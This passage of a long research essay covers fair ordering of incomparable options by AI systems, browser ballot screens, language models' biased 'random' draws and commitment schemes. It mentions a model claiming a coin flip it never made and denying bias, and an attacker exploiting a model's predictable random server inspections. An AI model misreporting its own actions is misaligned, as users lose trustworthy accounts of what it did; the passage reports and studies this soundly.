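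Shuffling the options separately for each user still leaves position as influential as before. Half the users still take whichever career comes first, though that career now differs from user to user. The computer scientists Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) point out in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* that a coin toss between two equally promising candidates for one position is fair only *ex ante*, before the toss. If the same two compete many times, with a new toss each time, they also end up with roughly equal numbers of positions.

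Nursing is in the repeated situation because it could be listed first for the next user, whereas the woman is in the other situation, since she asks once and sees one order. So a random order favours no career before the shuffle and hardly favours any across many users, but each answer still favours one.

### When one option beats another

An assistant will rarely know that all the options on its list are incomparable. Suppose the list contains N, C and N+, the slightly better-paid nursing career. An ordinary shuffle would put N above N+ half the time, though there is no reason to rank N higher.

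The assistant could restrict the draw to orders that put N+ above N. There are three:

- N+, N, C
- N+, C, N
- C, N+, N

If each is equally likely, N+ comes first two thirds of the time and C only one third. Without N on the list, N+ and C would each come first half the time. Adding a slightly worse version of nursing therefore makes the better version more likely to come first and cabinetmaking less likely. A nursing college that understood the method could improve its chances by advertising a second, worse course.

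To prevent this, the assistant can draw the leading option only from those that no other option on the list beats. N+ and C then get equal chances, however many inferior nursing courses there are. The assistant still has to make whatever comparisons it can before it draws.

Wrongly treating options as incomparable and shuffling them need not do much harm if the user can still see the whole list. Suppose one of three careers would be worth 10 to the user and the others 8, and users pick the top career half the time. Putting the best one first gives an average result of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, while shuffling gives 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 8, or about 8.67. The difference is even smaller if the assistant isn't sure which career is best, because it might have put the wrong one first.

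### Shuffling, shortlisting and drawing one

The user loses more if the assistant leaves options out of the answer. Suppose a town has twelve good cabinetmaking workshops. One specialises in restoring old furniture, which would suit a customer who owns some but hasn't mentioned it. The assistant could shuffle all twelve names, draw three, or draw one.

| Method | Chance that a given workshop gets the job | Chance that she sees the specialist |
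|---|---:|---:|
| Shuffle all twelve | 1/12 | 1 |
| Draw three and shuffle them | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Draw one | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The middle column applies if she hires somebody from the list and only position affects her choice. The methods are then equivalent for the workshops. They are very different for the customer, because she can correct for a bad order by reading to the end but can't choose a workshop the assistant never mentioned.

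A list of twelve names may not help her much either, since few people read every entry in a long list with equal care. A sensible compromise is to draw three at random, tell her that nine others met the same standard, and offer to show them. Asking what she wants built would be better still, because her answer might remove the need for a draw. If the assistant names only one workshop, she will take it as a recommendation, so the assistant should choose that one by lot only if she has agreed to a draw.

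Many assistants search for documents before they write an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If this search leaves out a workshop, shuffling the final list won't bring it back. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) describes a search component that ranks documents by a random draw in which more relevant documents are more likely to rank highly. A setting controls how much chance is involved, from an ordinary search at one extreme to more even exposure at the other. But the language model still determines which of the retrieved workshops appear in the answer and how much space each gets, so equal chances in the search don't guarantee equal chances in the answer.

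### What counts as one option

Somebody also has to decide which options go on the list, and that decision has more influence than the order. In the example with 1,000 users, the career in last place still gets 200 of them, but a career left off the list gets none.

How the options are grouped also affects the odds. Suppose the eligible careers are nursing, medicine, physiotherapy and cabinetmaking. If the assistant draws one of the four with equal chances, it picks health work three quarters of the time. If it first draws a field, health or craft, and then a career within that field, with equal chances at each stage, it picks health work half the time. The second method raises cabinetmaking's chance from 1/4 to 1/2 and lowers nursing's from 1/4 to 1/6.

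Neither method is neutral, because a fair lottery gives equal chances to whatever somebody has counted as an option and can't determine what should count. Someone who knows more about woodwork, for example, might divide cabinetmaking into joinery, furniture making, restoration and kitchen fitting. The list would then have seven names, and drawing one would give health work a 3/7 chance. Elster noticed the same difficulty with treating all outcomes as equally probable.

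When the assistant draws between workshops, each owner should get one chance, even an owner with three websites, because the owners are the people with claims to the work. Careers have no owners, so the assistant has to use the woman's question to decide what counts as one option. If she is wondering whether to work in health or in a craft, it should draw between those fields. If she has already compared four particular training courses, it should treat each course as an option.

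Grouping also affects shortlists. If the assistant draws two of the four careers at random, half the time both will be in health and the woman won't hear about cabinetmaking. It could prevent this by always pairing cabinetmaking with one health career, though each health career would then appear in only a third of the answers. *Towards FairRAG* includes a similar method, which fills the list so that about half the retrieved documents concern women and half concern men. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) defines exposure fairness as each group receiving a fair allocation of exposure. If the groups differ in size, an allocation that is fair to them can be unfair to their members.

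The usual way of randomizing a list makes such arrangements harder. A program gives each item a score, adds some randomness to the scores, and sorts by the result. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that for some problems no program of this kind can achieve the best trade-offs between usefulness and fairness, even with random scores. Choosing at random from several complete lists can do better. Here the assistant could write three lists, each pairing cabinetmaking with a different health career, and draw one.

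### Ranking under uncertain merit

Often the assistant has only weak evidence that one option is better. Singh and colleagues imagine two items with average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8 stars, each based on ten reviews. The first is only slightly more likely to be better, but a program that sorts by average rating would put it first every time.

They propose that an item's chance of a top place should match its chance of deserving that place. If the first item has a 55 per cent chance of being better, it should come first for about 550 out of 1,000 users and the other for about 450. More generally, they call a random ranking φ-fair, where φ is a number between 0 and 1, if for every item and every *k*

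P(the item appears in the top *k*) ≥ φ × P(the item is among the best *k*).

With φ at 1, the second item must come first 45 per cent of the time. With φ at 0.8, it must do so at least 0.8 × 45 = 36 per cent of the time. With φ at 0, the program can ignore fairness and sort by its best estimate. A simple method called Thompson sampling achieves full fairness. For each user, the program draws a possible merit for every item from the distribution its evidence supports, then sorts the items by those merits.

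Singh and colleagues used film ratings to test how much this worsens rankings. They ranked 40 films from a genre using only a tenth of the available ratings, so the program was quite uncertain about them. Full fairness reduced a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2 per cent in the most extreme versions. They describe 2 per cent as substantial by industry standards but not catastrophic.

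They also built a system that recommended papers to participants at a computer science conference in 2020. It ranked papers by estimated relevance for 213 users and by Thompson sampling for 248. Thompson sampling roughly halved the number of papers that received the least exposure. Users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations on average.

Users read an average of 2.7 abstracts with fair rankings and 3.7 without them, and added an average of 0.9 papers to their calendars instead of 1.4. However, they saved more bookmarks with fair rankings. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment had too few users to rule out a considerable loss of usefulness.

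In other cases, fairness can make recommendations much worse on average. Singh and colleagues describe a job portal with one known good candidate from a familiar group. An unfamiliar group is known to contain someone slightly better, but the portal can't identify that person. Similarly, suppose an established workshop has a merit of 1, while one of ten new workshops has a merit of 1.1 and the other nine have 0. The assistant can't tell the new workshops apart. The established workshop is certainly not the best, so a fully fair assistant never recommends it. The assistant recommends each new workshop a tenth of the time, giving customers an average merit of 1.1/10 = 0.11 instead of 1.

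Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the portal would have a strong incentive to learn more about the unfamiliar group. Until it did, nine customers out of ten would get a terrible kitchen. An assistant whose main duty is to the customer should use a low value of φ here, or learn about the newcomers without using her kitchen as a test.

The example also shows that their definition depends only on which item is better, not on how much better it is. They acknowledge that a research funder trying to be fair could hardly ever support a project with a 1 per cent chance of enormous success, and reply that such a funder should redefine merit to reflect what it values. Redefining merit is reasonable for a funder with a settled aim but harder for an assistant, because each user may care about something different.

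### From ignorance to incomparability

On Raz's and Chang's views, the probability that nursing is better than cabinetmaking is zero, and so is the probability that it is worse. Giving each career a 50 per cent chance of being better, so as to apply the same method, would therefore be a mistake. Singh and colleagues represent merit by a number and assume that no two items have equal merit, so one item is always better even if nobody knows which. The principle behind their method applies when one option has some chance of being at least as good as another. Neither career has such a chance, so the assistant could list nursing first every time without violating the principle.

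Singh and colleagues count an item among the best *k* if fewer than *k* items are better than it. Nothing is better than N or C, so each counts as the best one with probability 1. They can't both come first, so φ can't be 1. Each must come first with probability at least φ, and the two probabilities add up to 1, so φ can be at most ½, which requires an even draw. With *n* incomparable options, the highest value is 1/*n*, which requires giving each an equal chance of first place. If the list contains N+, N and C, then N doesn't count as the best one, because N+ is better. The highest value is again ½, and it requires N+ and C to have equal chances of first place and N to have none.

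So the mathematics extends to incomparable options, but the justification changes. When merit is uncertain, a workshop gets a 45 per cent chance of first place because that is the probability that it deserves it. Incomparable options all qualify for first place, and the draw decides which of them gets it. This justification is much closer to Broome's reason for giving people equal chances, so it may support a draw among workshops but not one between careers.

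Another approach is to sample different ways of weighing the considerations. Suppose nursing scores 9 for security and 4 for independence, and cabinetmaking scores 3 and 8. If *w* is the weight on security, nursing comes out ahead when

9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) > 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or *w* > 0.4.

If the assistant samples *w* evenly between 0 and 1, nursing wins 60 per cent of the time. Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis works roughly this way, recording how often each option reaches each rank across many weightings. The assistant could then put nursing first 60 per cent of the time. But if only weights between 0.2 and 0.6 are acceptable, nursing wins half the time, so the odds change even though the careers haven't. If the woman has a definite weighting that the assistant doesn't know, these odds estimate the chance that it favours nursing, though the assistant could also just ask her.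 If she has none, the 60 per cent isn't the probability of anything, and treating it as one is the mistake Williams warned against.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) presents a method for tasks like choosing research proposals. The method needs no probabilities, only a range of possible quality for each proposal. It then chooses the odds that maximise the expected number of top proposals selected in the worst case. For example, suppose a funder can pay for only one of two proposals, and the first's quality could be anywhere from 6 to 9 and the second's from 7 to 8. Either could be better. If the funder selects the first with probability *p*, its chance of selecting the better one is *p* if the first is better and 1 − *p* if the second is. The method maximises the smaller of these chances, so it sets *p* to ½.

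Goldberg and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data modelled on a Swiss research funder and two machine-learning conferences. It did as well as existing methods on average and better in the worst case. If the ranges represent acceptable weightings instead of unknown quality, the same reasoning supports an even draw between N and C. That draw gives the woman at least a 50 per cent chance of getting the career that ranks higher under whichever weighting she later adopts. This seems a better extension than inventing probabilities, but it matters only if she will adopt a weighting and care which career it ranks higher.

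### Ballots for candidates and browsers

Election officials have long had to deal with the effect of ballot order. California draws a random alphabet to order the candidates for statewide office and rotates the list from one Assembly district to the next. With 80 districts and four candidates, each candidate comes first in 20 districts. A single random order for the whole state would give every candidate an equal chance of coming first, but whoever was drawn first would be first in every district. Rotation still doesn't equalize everything, because districts differ in how many people vote and whom they support.

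An assistant that kept a central record could rotate its options too. In the example with 1,000 users, each career would come first 333 or 334 times. But the standard deviation of the number of users choosing a given career would fall only from 14.9 to 14.4, because most of the variation comes from the users' own choices. Rotation makes more difference when few people ask, as when the assistant rotates among the workshops in a small town.

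Software companies have used random order on a large scale. In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would offer Windows users a choice of browsers, to settle a case about bundling Internet Explorer with Windows. It first planned to list the browsers alphabetically by maker. According to IT World Canada, several competitors objected because Apple's Safari, which few Windows users had, would come first. The final agreement required a new random order each time the list appeared.

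The Slovak technology site DSL.sk soon noticed that the order didn't look random. Rob Weir (2010), in *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle*, ran the code 10,000 times in Internet Explorer to check. A proper shuffle would have put each of the five browsers in each position about 20 per cent of the time.

| Browser | First place | Last place |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chrome | 26.0% | 5.7% |
| Opera | 21.3% | 25.4% |
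| Firefox | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Safari | 18.7% | 6.1% |
| Internet Explorer | 13.0% | 50.3% |

Microsoft had sorted the list with a comparison that gave a random result each time. A sorting routine compares pairs of items and relies on the results being consistent. If Chrome goes before Opera and Opera before Safari, then Chrome must go before Safari. Without that consistency, the final order depends on the details of the routine. When Weir ran the same code in Firefox, Safari came last 53 per cent of the time and Internet Explorer only 6 per cent. The Fisher–Yates shuffle, known since 1938, solves this by filling each position with an item drawn at random from those not yet placed. In Weir's test, it put every browser in every position between 19 and 21 per cent of the time.

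Weir thought the error was a beginner's mistake rather than a trick, and in Internet Explorer it put Microsoft's own browser at a disadvantage. Microsoft replaced the code within about a week of his article, and iTnews' *Microsoft amends code for browser ballot screen* quotes the company confirming the change. The case shows that a randomized order can be badly biased even when nobody intends it and the company is legally required to get it right.

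The European Commission considered the screen a success. Its press release *Antitrust* (2013) reports that people had downloaded 84 million browsers through the screen by November 2010. It also announces a €561 million fine for Microsoft, which had failed to show the screen to 15 million users between May 2011 and July 2012. Download counts don't measure how many people changed the browser they used. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, compares Europe with countries that had no such screen and estimates that the screen reduced Internet Explorer's market share by about 2 per cent at most.

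Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required similar screens on phones. Apple's *About the browser choice screen in the EU* lists the eligible browsers for each country alphabetically, but says each user sees them in a random order. Its list for iPhones in Austria, current in November 2025, has twelve browsers. Shuffling gives each of them a 1 in 12 chance of coming first, but only browsers that meet the conditions for the list are included.

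Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, compared Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 others. From 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox had 113 per cent more daily users on iPhones and iPads than it would otherwise have had, and 12 per cent more on Android. They attribute the gap between Apple devices and Android mainly to how the companies introduced the screens, since Apple's screen also appeared on existing devices, while Android's appeared mostly on new ones. The researchers had no data on other browsers, and two of them work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

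Vasquez Duque estimates that the Act reduced Google's share of search by less than 1 per cent and Chrome's share of browsers by less than 2.5 per cent. These small losses are compatible with large percentage gains for small browsers, because a browser with 1 per cent of the market can double its users by taking only one percentage point from the market leader.

We can't tell from either finding how much the random order contributed, because both compare having a screen with having none. The best evidence about order is still Mozilla's experiment. Although it tested other design choices too, it randomized the browsers' positions, which let the experimenters measure the effect of position. A random order stops any one browser from always getting the advantage of first place, but it doesn't make people consider the options more carefully.

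### Alphabetical order and stated criteria

The competitors' objection to Microsoft's first plan applies to any alphabetical list that many people see. If the first position attracts half the choices, alphabetical order gives the same option that advantage every time. The order also depends on things unrelated to the options themselves, such as the language of the list. Cabinetmaking comes before nursing in English but after it in German, where the words are *Tischlerei* and *Krankenpflege*. Businesses can also choose names that begin with A to appear near the top.

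Still, alphabetical order is easy for the reader to recognize, so she is unlikely to think that cabinetmaking comes first because it would suit her better. A shuffled list looks like a ranked one unless the assistant explains it. Alphabetical order may therefore be better for one person's private list, where unequal treatment of the options across thousands of users isn't a concern, but a shuffle is better when the same answer goes to many people and their choices together affect somebody's income.

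The assistant could also sort the careers by a stated criterion. A list labelled "in order of average starting pay" gives the woman a true comparison in one respect, which she can ignore if pay doesn't matter to her. But whoever chooses the criterion can decide which career comes first. Nursing might come first if the list is sorted by pay, and cabinetmaking if it is sorted by control over working hours. If she names the criterion herself, this problem largely disappears, and she gets the comparison she asked for.

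A criterion can also make a tiny difference look like a reason. Singh and colleagues describe an employer who picks an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90. They regard this choice as essentially random, except that the employer can defend the rule. An assistant that sorts workshops by customer rating should therefore treat nearly equal ratings as ties and list the tied workshops in random order.

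Companies could state in the documents that govern their assistants' behaviour which of these methods they use. OpenAI has such a document, the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. A useful rule would specify when the assistant ranks options on merit, how it orders them when it finds no ranking, and what it tells the user about the order.

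Outsiders could then check whether the assistant follows the rule. Singh and colleagues point out that nobody can verify that a single decision was random, but statistical tests can reveal a bias over many decisions. Weir recommended regular audits of the browser screen for this reason. A tester could ask an assistant the woman's question 10,000 times in separate conversations. If it shuffles two careers fairly, nursing should come first about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,300 would be six standard deviations too high, and the company would have to explain why its assistant lists nursing first so often.

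## Whether a language model can draw at random

If a company's assistant lists nursing first too often, the company may have asked the language model to shuffle the options. This mistake is easy to make because a model often answers the same question differently in different conversations, which can look random even when the options don't each have a fair chance.

### Where the variation comes from

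A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score. Separate software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token with an ordinary random number generator. If token *i* has score *s*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / (exp(*s*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*s*ₙ/*T*)).

This is the softmax formula, and *T* is the temperature, which the operator can usually set. At a temperature of 1, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At a temperature of 2, their probabilities are about 51, 31 and 19 per cent.

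The software draws each token at random, but with probabilities that depend on the model's training. A request for a random choice between nursing (N) and cabinetmaking (C) produces a fair draw only if it leads the model to give both the same probability. Raising the temperature narrows a gap between them but doesn't close it. At temperature *T*, the odds between two tokens with scores *s*₁ and *s*₂ are exp((*s*₁ − *s*₂)/*T*) to 1, which is more than 1 whenever *s*₁ is higher.

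*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on choosing between options with stated probabilities, and found gaps of more than 14 between the top two scores on some tasks. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70:30 split would take a temperature of 14/ln(70/30), or about 16.5. The highest setting available was 2, which still gives odds of about 1,100 to 1 for the top option.

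Higher temperatures also make irrelevant tokens more likely. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked several models to toss coins and found that at temperatures above 1.5, the answers contained too much stray text for the researchers to identify a result.

### What happens when people ask for a coin toss

Van Koevering and Kleinberg's results are now mainly of historical interest, but newer models have similar problems. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 200 choices between equivalent options, repeating each one 50 times with reasoning switched off. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) made 1,000 separate requests for each of 15 probability distributions. Ten of its eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed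 the statistical test on every distribution. The paper also tested six models on practical tasks, such as writing exam questions with the correct answer in a random position.

| Task | Model | Requests | Most common answer | Fair share | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Toss a coin | Llama 3 | 660 | Heads, 100% | 50% | Van Koevering and Kleinberg |
| Toss a coin | GPT-4o | 200 | Heads, 85% | 50% | Jang and colleagues |
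| Toss a coin | GPT-5.1 | 50 | Heads, 84% | 50% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Number from 1 to 10 | GPT-4o | 200 | 7, 97% | 10% | Jang and colleagues |
| Number from 1 to 100 | GPT-4o | 200 | 42, 78% | 1% | Jang and colleagues |
| Position of the correct answer | GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | C, 55% | 25% | Zhao and colleagues |
| One of seven coat colours | Llama 3.3 | 1,000 | Green, 96% | 14% | Zhao and colleagues |

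Even with only fifty tosses, 84 per cent heads is almost five standard deviations above the 50 per cent expected from a fair coin, because one standard deviation is about 7 percentage points.

People are biased too, though less extremely. In a study by Kubovy and Psotka, 28 per cent of 1,770 people asked for a digit from 0 to 9 chose 7 (cited in Ansari's *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, 2026).

A developer can't easily measure the bias once and correct for it, because it changes with the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.1 gave 54 per cent heads when Zheng and colleagues asked in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave tails in English, Chinese and Spanish but leaned towards heads in French. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time. Even a trivial difference between the options can affect the choice. Zheng and colleagues showed models four identical roses,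 one of them blurred so slightly that people would hardly notice, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the blurred one in 44 of 50 trials.

Much of the problem seems to come from the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions. Ansari compared 15 models before and after this training, calculating the probability of every number instead of counting answers. All 15 spread their probability less evenly afterwards. Before the training, one small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, had about 13 per cent of its probability in the wrong places for an even spread when asked for a number from 1 to 30. Afterwards it put almost all its probability on 17. Making models more capable may not fix this, since Zheng and colleagues found that the models people rated most highly tended to be the least random.

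The woman also cannot rely on what the assistant tells her about the draw. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, it chose A in all 200 requests. Yet it stated the correct percentages when they asked it to describe the distribution. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values affect their answers, gives examples of texts in which a model denies being biased. In one, the model reports that a coin flip came up tails, which a model can write without flipping a coin.

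### Unpredictable to whom

A fair draw must be unpredictable as well as give each option an equal chance. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked GPT-4, at a temperature of zero, for a sequence of coin tosses, it often alternated strictly between heads and tails. Half the results were heads, but anyone who had seen one toss could predict the next.

Elster applied a better standard to the two travellers and their bird: the parties must be unable to predict or influence the event that decides the draw. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) show how an attacker can exploit a draw that falls short of this standard. They told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, with equal chances. An attacker who knows the inspection rates will attack the server inspected least often. If the rates are equal, the attacker succeeds 75 per cent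 of the time. At the models' actual rates over 1,024 separate requests, the attacker would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time.

The same weakness would matter if an assistant drew lots between cabinetmaking workshops, because an owner who discovered that the model usually picks the third name on a list could try to get listed third.

A physical device can fail too, as in the badly mixed draft lottery of 1940. Each serial number had about a 27 per cent chance of coming up in the first 2,400 draws, yet none of the numbers in one block of about 300 did. The chance of that was roughly 0.73³⁰⁰, and Elster cites a figure of less than one in 15 × 10⁴⁰. After a similar failure in 1970, officials got the mixing right in 1971. A model's bias is easier to exploit than that of a badly mixed drum, since anyone with access to the model can measure it beforehand by asking the same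 question a few hundred times.

### Drawing outside the model

The obvious remedy is to let a separate program make the draw. Gu and colleagues gave models a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to use it to choose from a list. In one example, the number was 0.639 and the list had seven colours. The model multiplied 0.639 by 7, rounded the result down to 4, and took the colour in that position, counting from zero. All but the smallest models in one family did this well enough to pass a test of whether they chose the options equally often. For N and C, the rule could be as simple as "nursing if the number is below 0.5".

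Letting the model write and run its own code is less reliable. Most random number generators are fixed calculations that start from a number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same results. Elster quotes the mathematician John von Neumann as saying that anyone who tries to produce random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin". When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run code, the results were nearly deterministic, apparently because the system started each run from the same seed. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped, but some didn't always do it, and requests at almost the same moment could still give related results. Asking a model to invent the seed brought back the original bias. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models access to a generator that keeps running between requests.

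Another option is to shuffle the careers before the model sees them and then let it choose. This removes a bias towards a position in the list but not a bias towards a career. Suppose the model picks nursing 95 per cent of the time when nursing comes first and 75 per cent when it comes second. With a fair shuffle, it picks nursing (95 + 75)/2 = 85 per cent of the time.

The program can remove both biases by randomly labelling one career A and the other B, then asking the model to pick a letter without showing it which career each letter stands for. Even if the model always picks A, each career has a 50 per cent chance, just as a biased coin gives a fair result when the options are randomly assigned to heads and tails. But the program's random labelling already provides the randomness needed for a fair draw, so the program could pick the career without the model.

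### Prompting for randomness

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, try to get fair draws from a model without an outside generator by telling it to write a random string of characters and then use the string to choose. Suppose it writes "k7Qz". Computers store these characters as the numbers 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. If even totals mean nursing and odd totals mean cabinetmaking, the answer is cabinetmaking.

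A long string can be much fairer than the characters in it. Suppose each character independently has a 70 per cent chance of having an odd number. With *n* characters, the chance of an odd total is

½ × (1 − (−0.4)ⁿ).

That is 70 per cent for one character, 48.7 per cent for four and 49.97 per cent for eight. Real strings won't approach 50 per cent this neatly, because each character depends on the earlier ones, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for some dependent strings when the model uses a more complicated calculation.

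Misaki and Akiba tested five models, with ten sets of 100 trials for each task. For a fair coin, their method cut the distance between DeepSeek-R1's results and an even split from 0.036 to 0.003, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. An ordinary random number generator scored 0.002. The method also helped GPT-4o, although Jang and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to follow a sampling procedure step by step barely improved its results. That procedure probably helped so little because it depended on a random number the model had to generate, and that number was biased. Misaki and Akiba's method combines many small choices, whose biases can largely cancel out.

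The method can still fail if the model makes an arithmetic mistake, always starts the string with the same characters and uses only those, or is too small to follow the instructions. Also, when the model writes the string, its context already includes which career goes with an odd total, so the woman can't rule out that a bias towards one career affected the string.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes a prompt in which a program supplies a draw and the model accepts or rejects it. To turn fair tosses into results that are 75 per cent heads, the model must accept every head and a third of the tails, so it still has to make a random choice about each tail. For an even choice between N and C, the program's toss is already fair, so the model doesn't need to make a random choice.

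Misaki and Akiba's method could be useful when no outside random number generator is available, but an assistant that can call a reliable one has little reason to use anything else.

### Checking a single draw

The woman can't tell whether a draw was fair by looking at the result. People are poor judges of randomness even when they see many results. Elster describes an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which 20 marbles went at random to five children. People thought 4-4-5-4-3 was a more likely distribution than 4-4-4-4-4, which is in fact 1.25 times as likely.

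She could toss her own coin, which is the best solution for a private choice because she doesn't have to trust anyone. If she wants the assistant to make the draw, she and the company can use a commitment. This relies on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any number into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long random number from its fingerprint, or to find two numbers with the same fingerprint.

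1. They agree that an even total means nursing and an odd total means cabinetmaking.
2. The company's program generates a secret seed, say 4,827, and sends her its fingerprint.
3. She replies with a number of her own, say 316.
4. The program reveals the seed. The total is 5,143, so the result is cabinetmaking.
5. She calculates the fingerprint of 4,827 and checks that it matches the one she received.

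A real seed would need dozens of digits, because she could calculate the fingerprint of every four-digit number and find the secret before replying.

Her own number is essential. Without it, a company that wanted her to become a nurse could generate seeds until it got an even one, which would take two attempts on average, and then send the fingerprint. The check in step 5 would not detect this. The company also has to send the fingerprint before it sees her number, because otherwise it could choose a seed that gave the result it wanted.

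Elster's safeguard against manipulation is to let a past event decide the draw, because nobody can change it. The commitment has a similar effect, since the company fixes the seed before she chooses her number, and she chooses without knowing the seed. But the company could still claim a technical fault and redraw whenever it disliked the total. If it favoured nursing and redrew once when nursing lost, nursing's chance would rise from 1/2 to 3/4.

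In a draw between workshops, the owners also need to be able to check the result. The company could announce in advance that it will add the outcome of a future public event, such as the next national lottery draw, to the seed. The customer and the company then couldn't arrange the result between them, as long as neither could influence the event.

### Asking again

A fair generator doesn't make the draw fair if somebody can repeat it until they like the result. If the woman secretly wants cabinetmaking and allows herself up to *k* draws, her chance of getting it is 1 − (½)ᵏ, which is 75 per cent with two draws and 97 per cent with five. She can bias the result even without planning to. If she accepts cabinetmaking at once but asks for the best of three whenever nursing comes up first, cabinetmaking has a chance of ½ + ½ × ¼ = 62.5 per cent.

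This may be harmless when she is choosing her own career. She is free to ignore the draw, and wanting another one may show her that she prefers cabinetmaking after all. She would be mistaken only if she still believed that chance had decided.

Redrawing matters more when other people have a stake in the result. The company can make it harder by storing the first result and returning it whenever the same customer asks the same question, though she could reword the question or open another account. The company could also record how often people redraw.

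Checking the draws alone would not show whether people redraw until they get the option they want. Suppose an assistant draws fairly among ten workshops, but every customer keeps asking until it names the same well-known one. That workshop gets every job, even though it comes up in about 10 per cent of all draws, as expected when the draws are fair.

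## Whether people use chance when they cannot compare

A draw that nobody can rig is of little use if people torn between two options don't want one. Elster found that people seldom use lotteries for decisions about their own lives, but economists have since offered people chance devices in experiments, and many accepted. It is harder to tell why they accepted, because someone who tosses a coin between nursing (N) and cabinetmaking (C) may be unable to rank them, may think them equally good, or may want the coin for some other reason.

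### The bonus test

An experimenter can rule out indifference by applying the small-improvement test to people's behavior rather than their judgments. Suppose the woman chooses to toss a coin between N and C, and the experimenter then adds $1,000 a year to the nursing salary. If she still chooses to toss, she wasn't indifferent.

She could still want to toss a coin after the bonus, even though she can rank the careers. Suppose the two value functions score nursing (N) at 10 and 6, and C at 6 and 10, and the bonus adds half a point to both of nursing's scores. Suppose also that she is cautious and values everything by the lower of its two scores.

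| Option | First function | Second function | Her value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| N | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| N+ | 10.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Toss between N and C | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Toss between N+ and C | 8.25 | 8.25 | 8.25 |

This woman has complete preferences. If she had to choose a career without tossing, she would be indifferent between N and C and would prefer N+ to C. But she prefers the toss in both cases as a hedge against a low score on either function, so the bonus test can't distinguish her from someone who has no ranking. Requiring people to give up points for the toss helps a little to tell them apart. The hedger would give up almost 2 points to toss between N and C, whereas someone who can't rank the toss against either career has no particular reason to give up any, though nothing forbids it.

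### Twenty-one rows

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, built a series of small bonuses into one experiment. They asked 55 people at Maastricht University to choose between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of their chosen colour would win them €15. A colleague had secretly filled one urn, so nobody else knew its mixture. The other urn's mixture was known and changed over 21 rows, from 100 winning balls to none in steps of five. In each row, people could choose either urn or let a fair random device choose for them.

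Someone who thinks the secret urn has a 40 per cent chance of winning, for example, should be indifferent in one row at most. The known urn's expected winnings change by 0.05 × €15 = €0.75 from one row to the next, which should be enough to end any indifference. But 48 per cent of participants chose the chance device in two or more rows, mostly consecutive ones. This makes sense if they had no single estimate of the secret urn's chance of winning. Someone who thinks that chance could be anywhere from 33 to 47 per cent would find it hard to rank the secret urn against a known urn with 35, 40 or 45 winning balls.

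To check whether people were just making mistakes, Cettolin and Riedl offered another 50 people a guaranteed €7.50 instead of the secret urn. Of those analysed, 90 per cent chose the device no more than once. For a third group, they raised the secret urn's prize to €20. People should then need a higher known chance of winning from the other urn before giving up the secret one, and they did choose the device at higher known chances.

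The samples were small, and Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of the first 55 people from their main analysis for making choices such as turning down a certain win, although including them gave similar results. A more serious problem is that people may also choose a toss between a known urn and a secret one as a hedge. Cettolin and Riedl addressed this in a later experiment, reported in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019). About half of the people who had shown the puzzling pattern behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they wanted to randomize for its own advantages, and the rest fitted both descriptions. If the same proportions held in the first experiment, only about a quarter of all participants clearly chose chance because they couldn't compare.

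### The same question three times

People can also randomize without a coin, by giving different answers when asked the same question again. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) reports an experiment in which 80 students in Los Angeles chose between two gambles at a time. Some choices were easy, such as 100 tokens for certain against a gamble that usually paid 20 and never more than 101. Others were hard, such as a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, against an even chance of 16 or 94.

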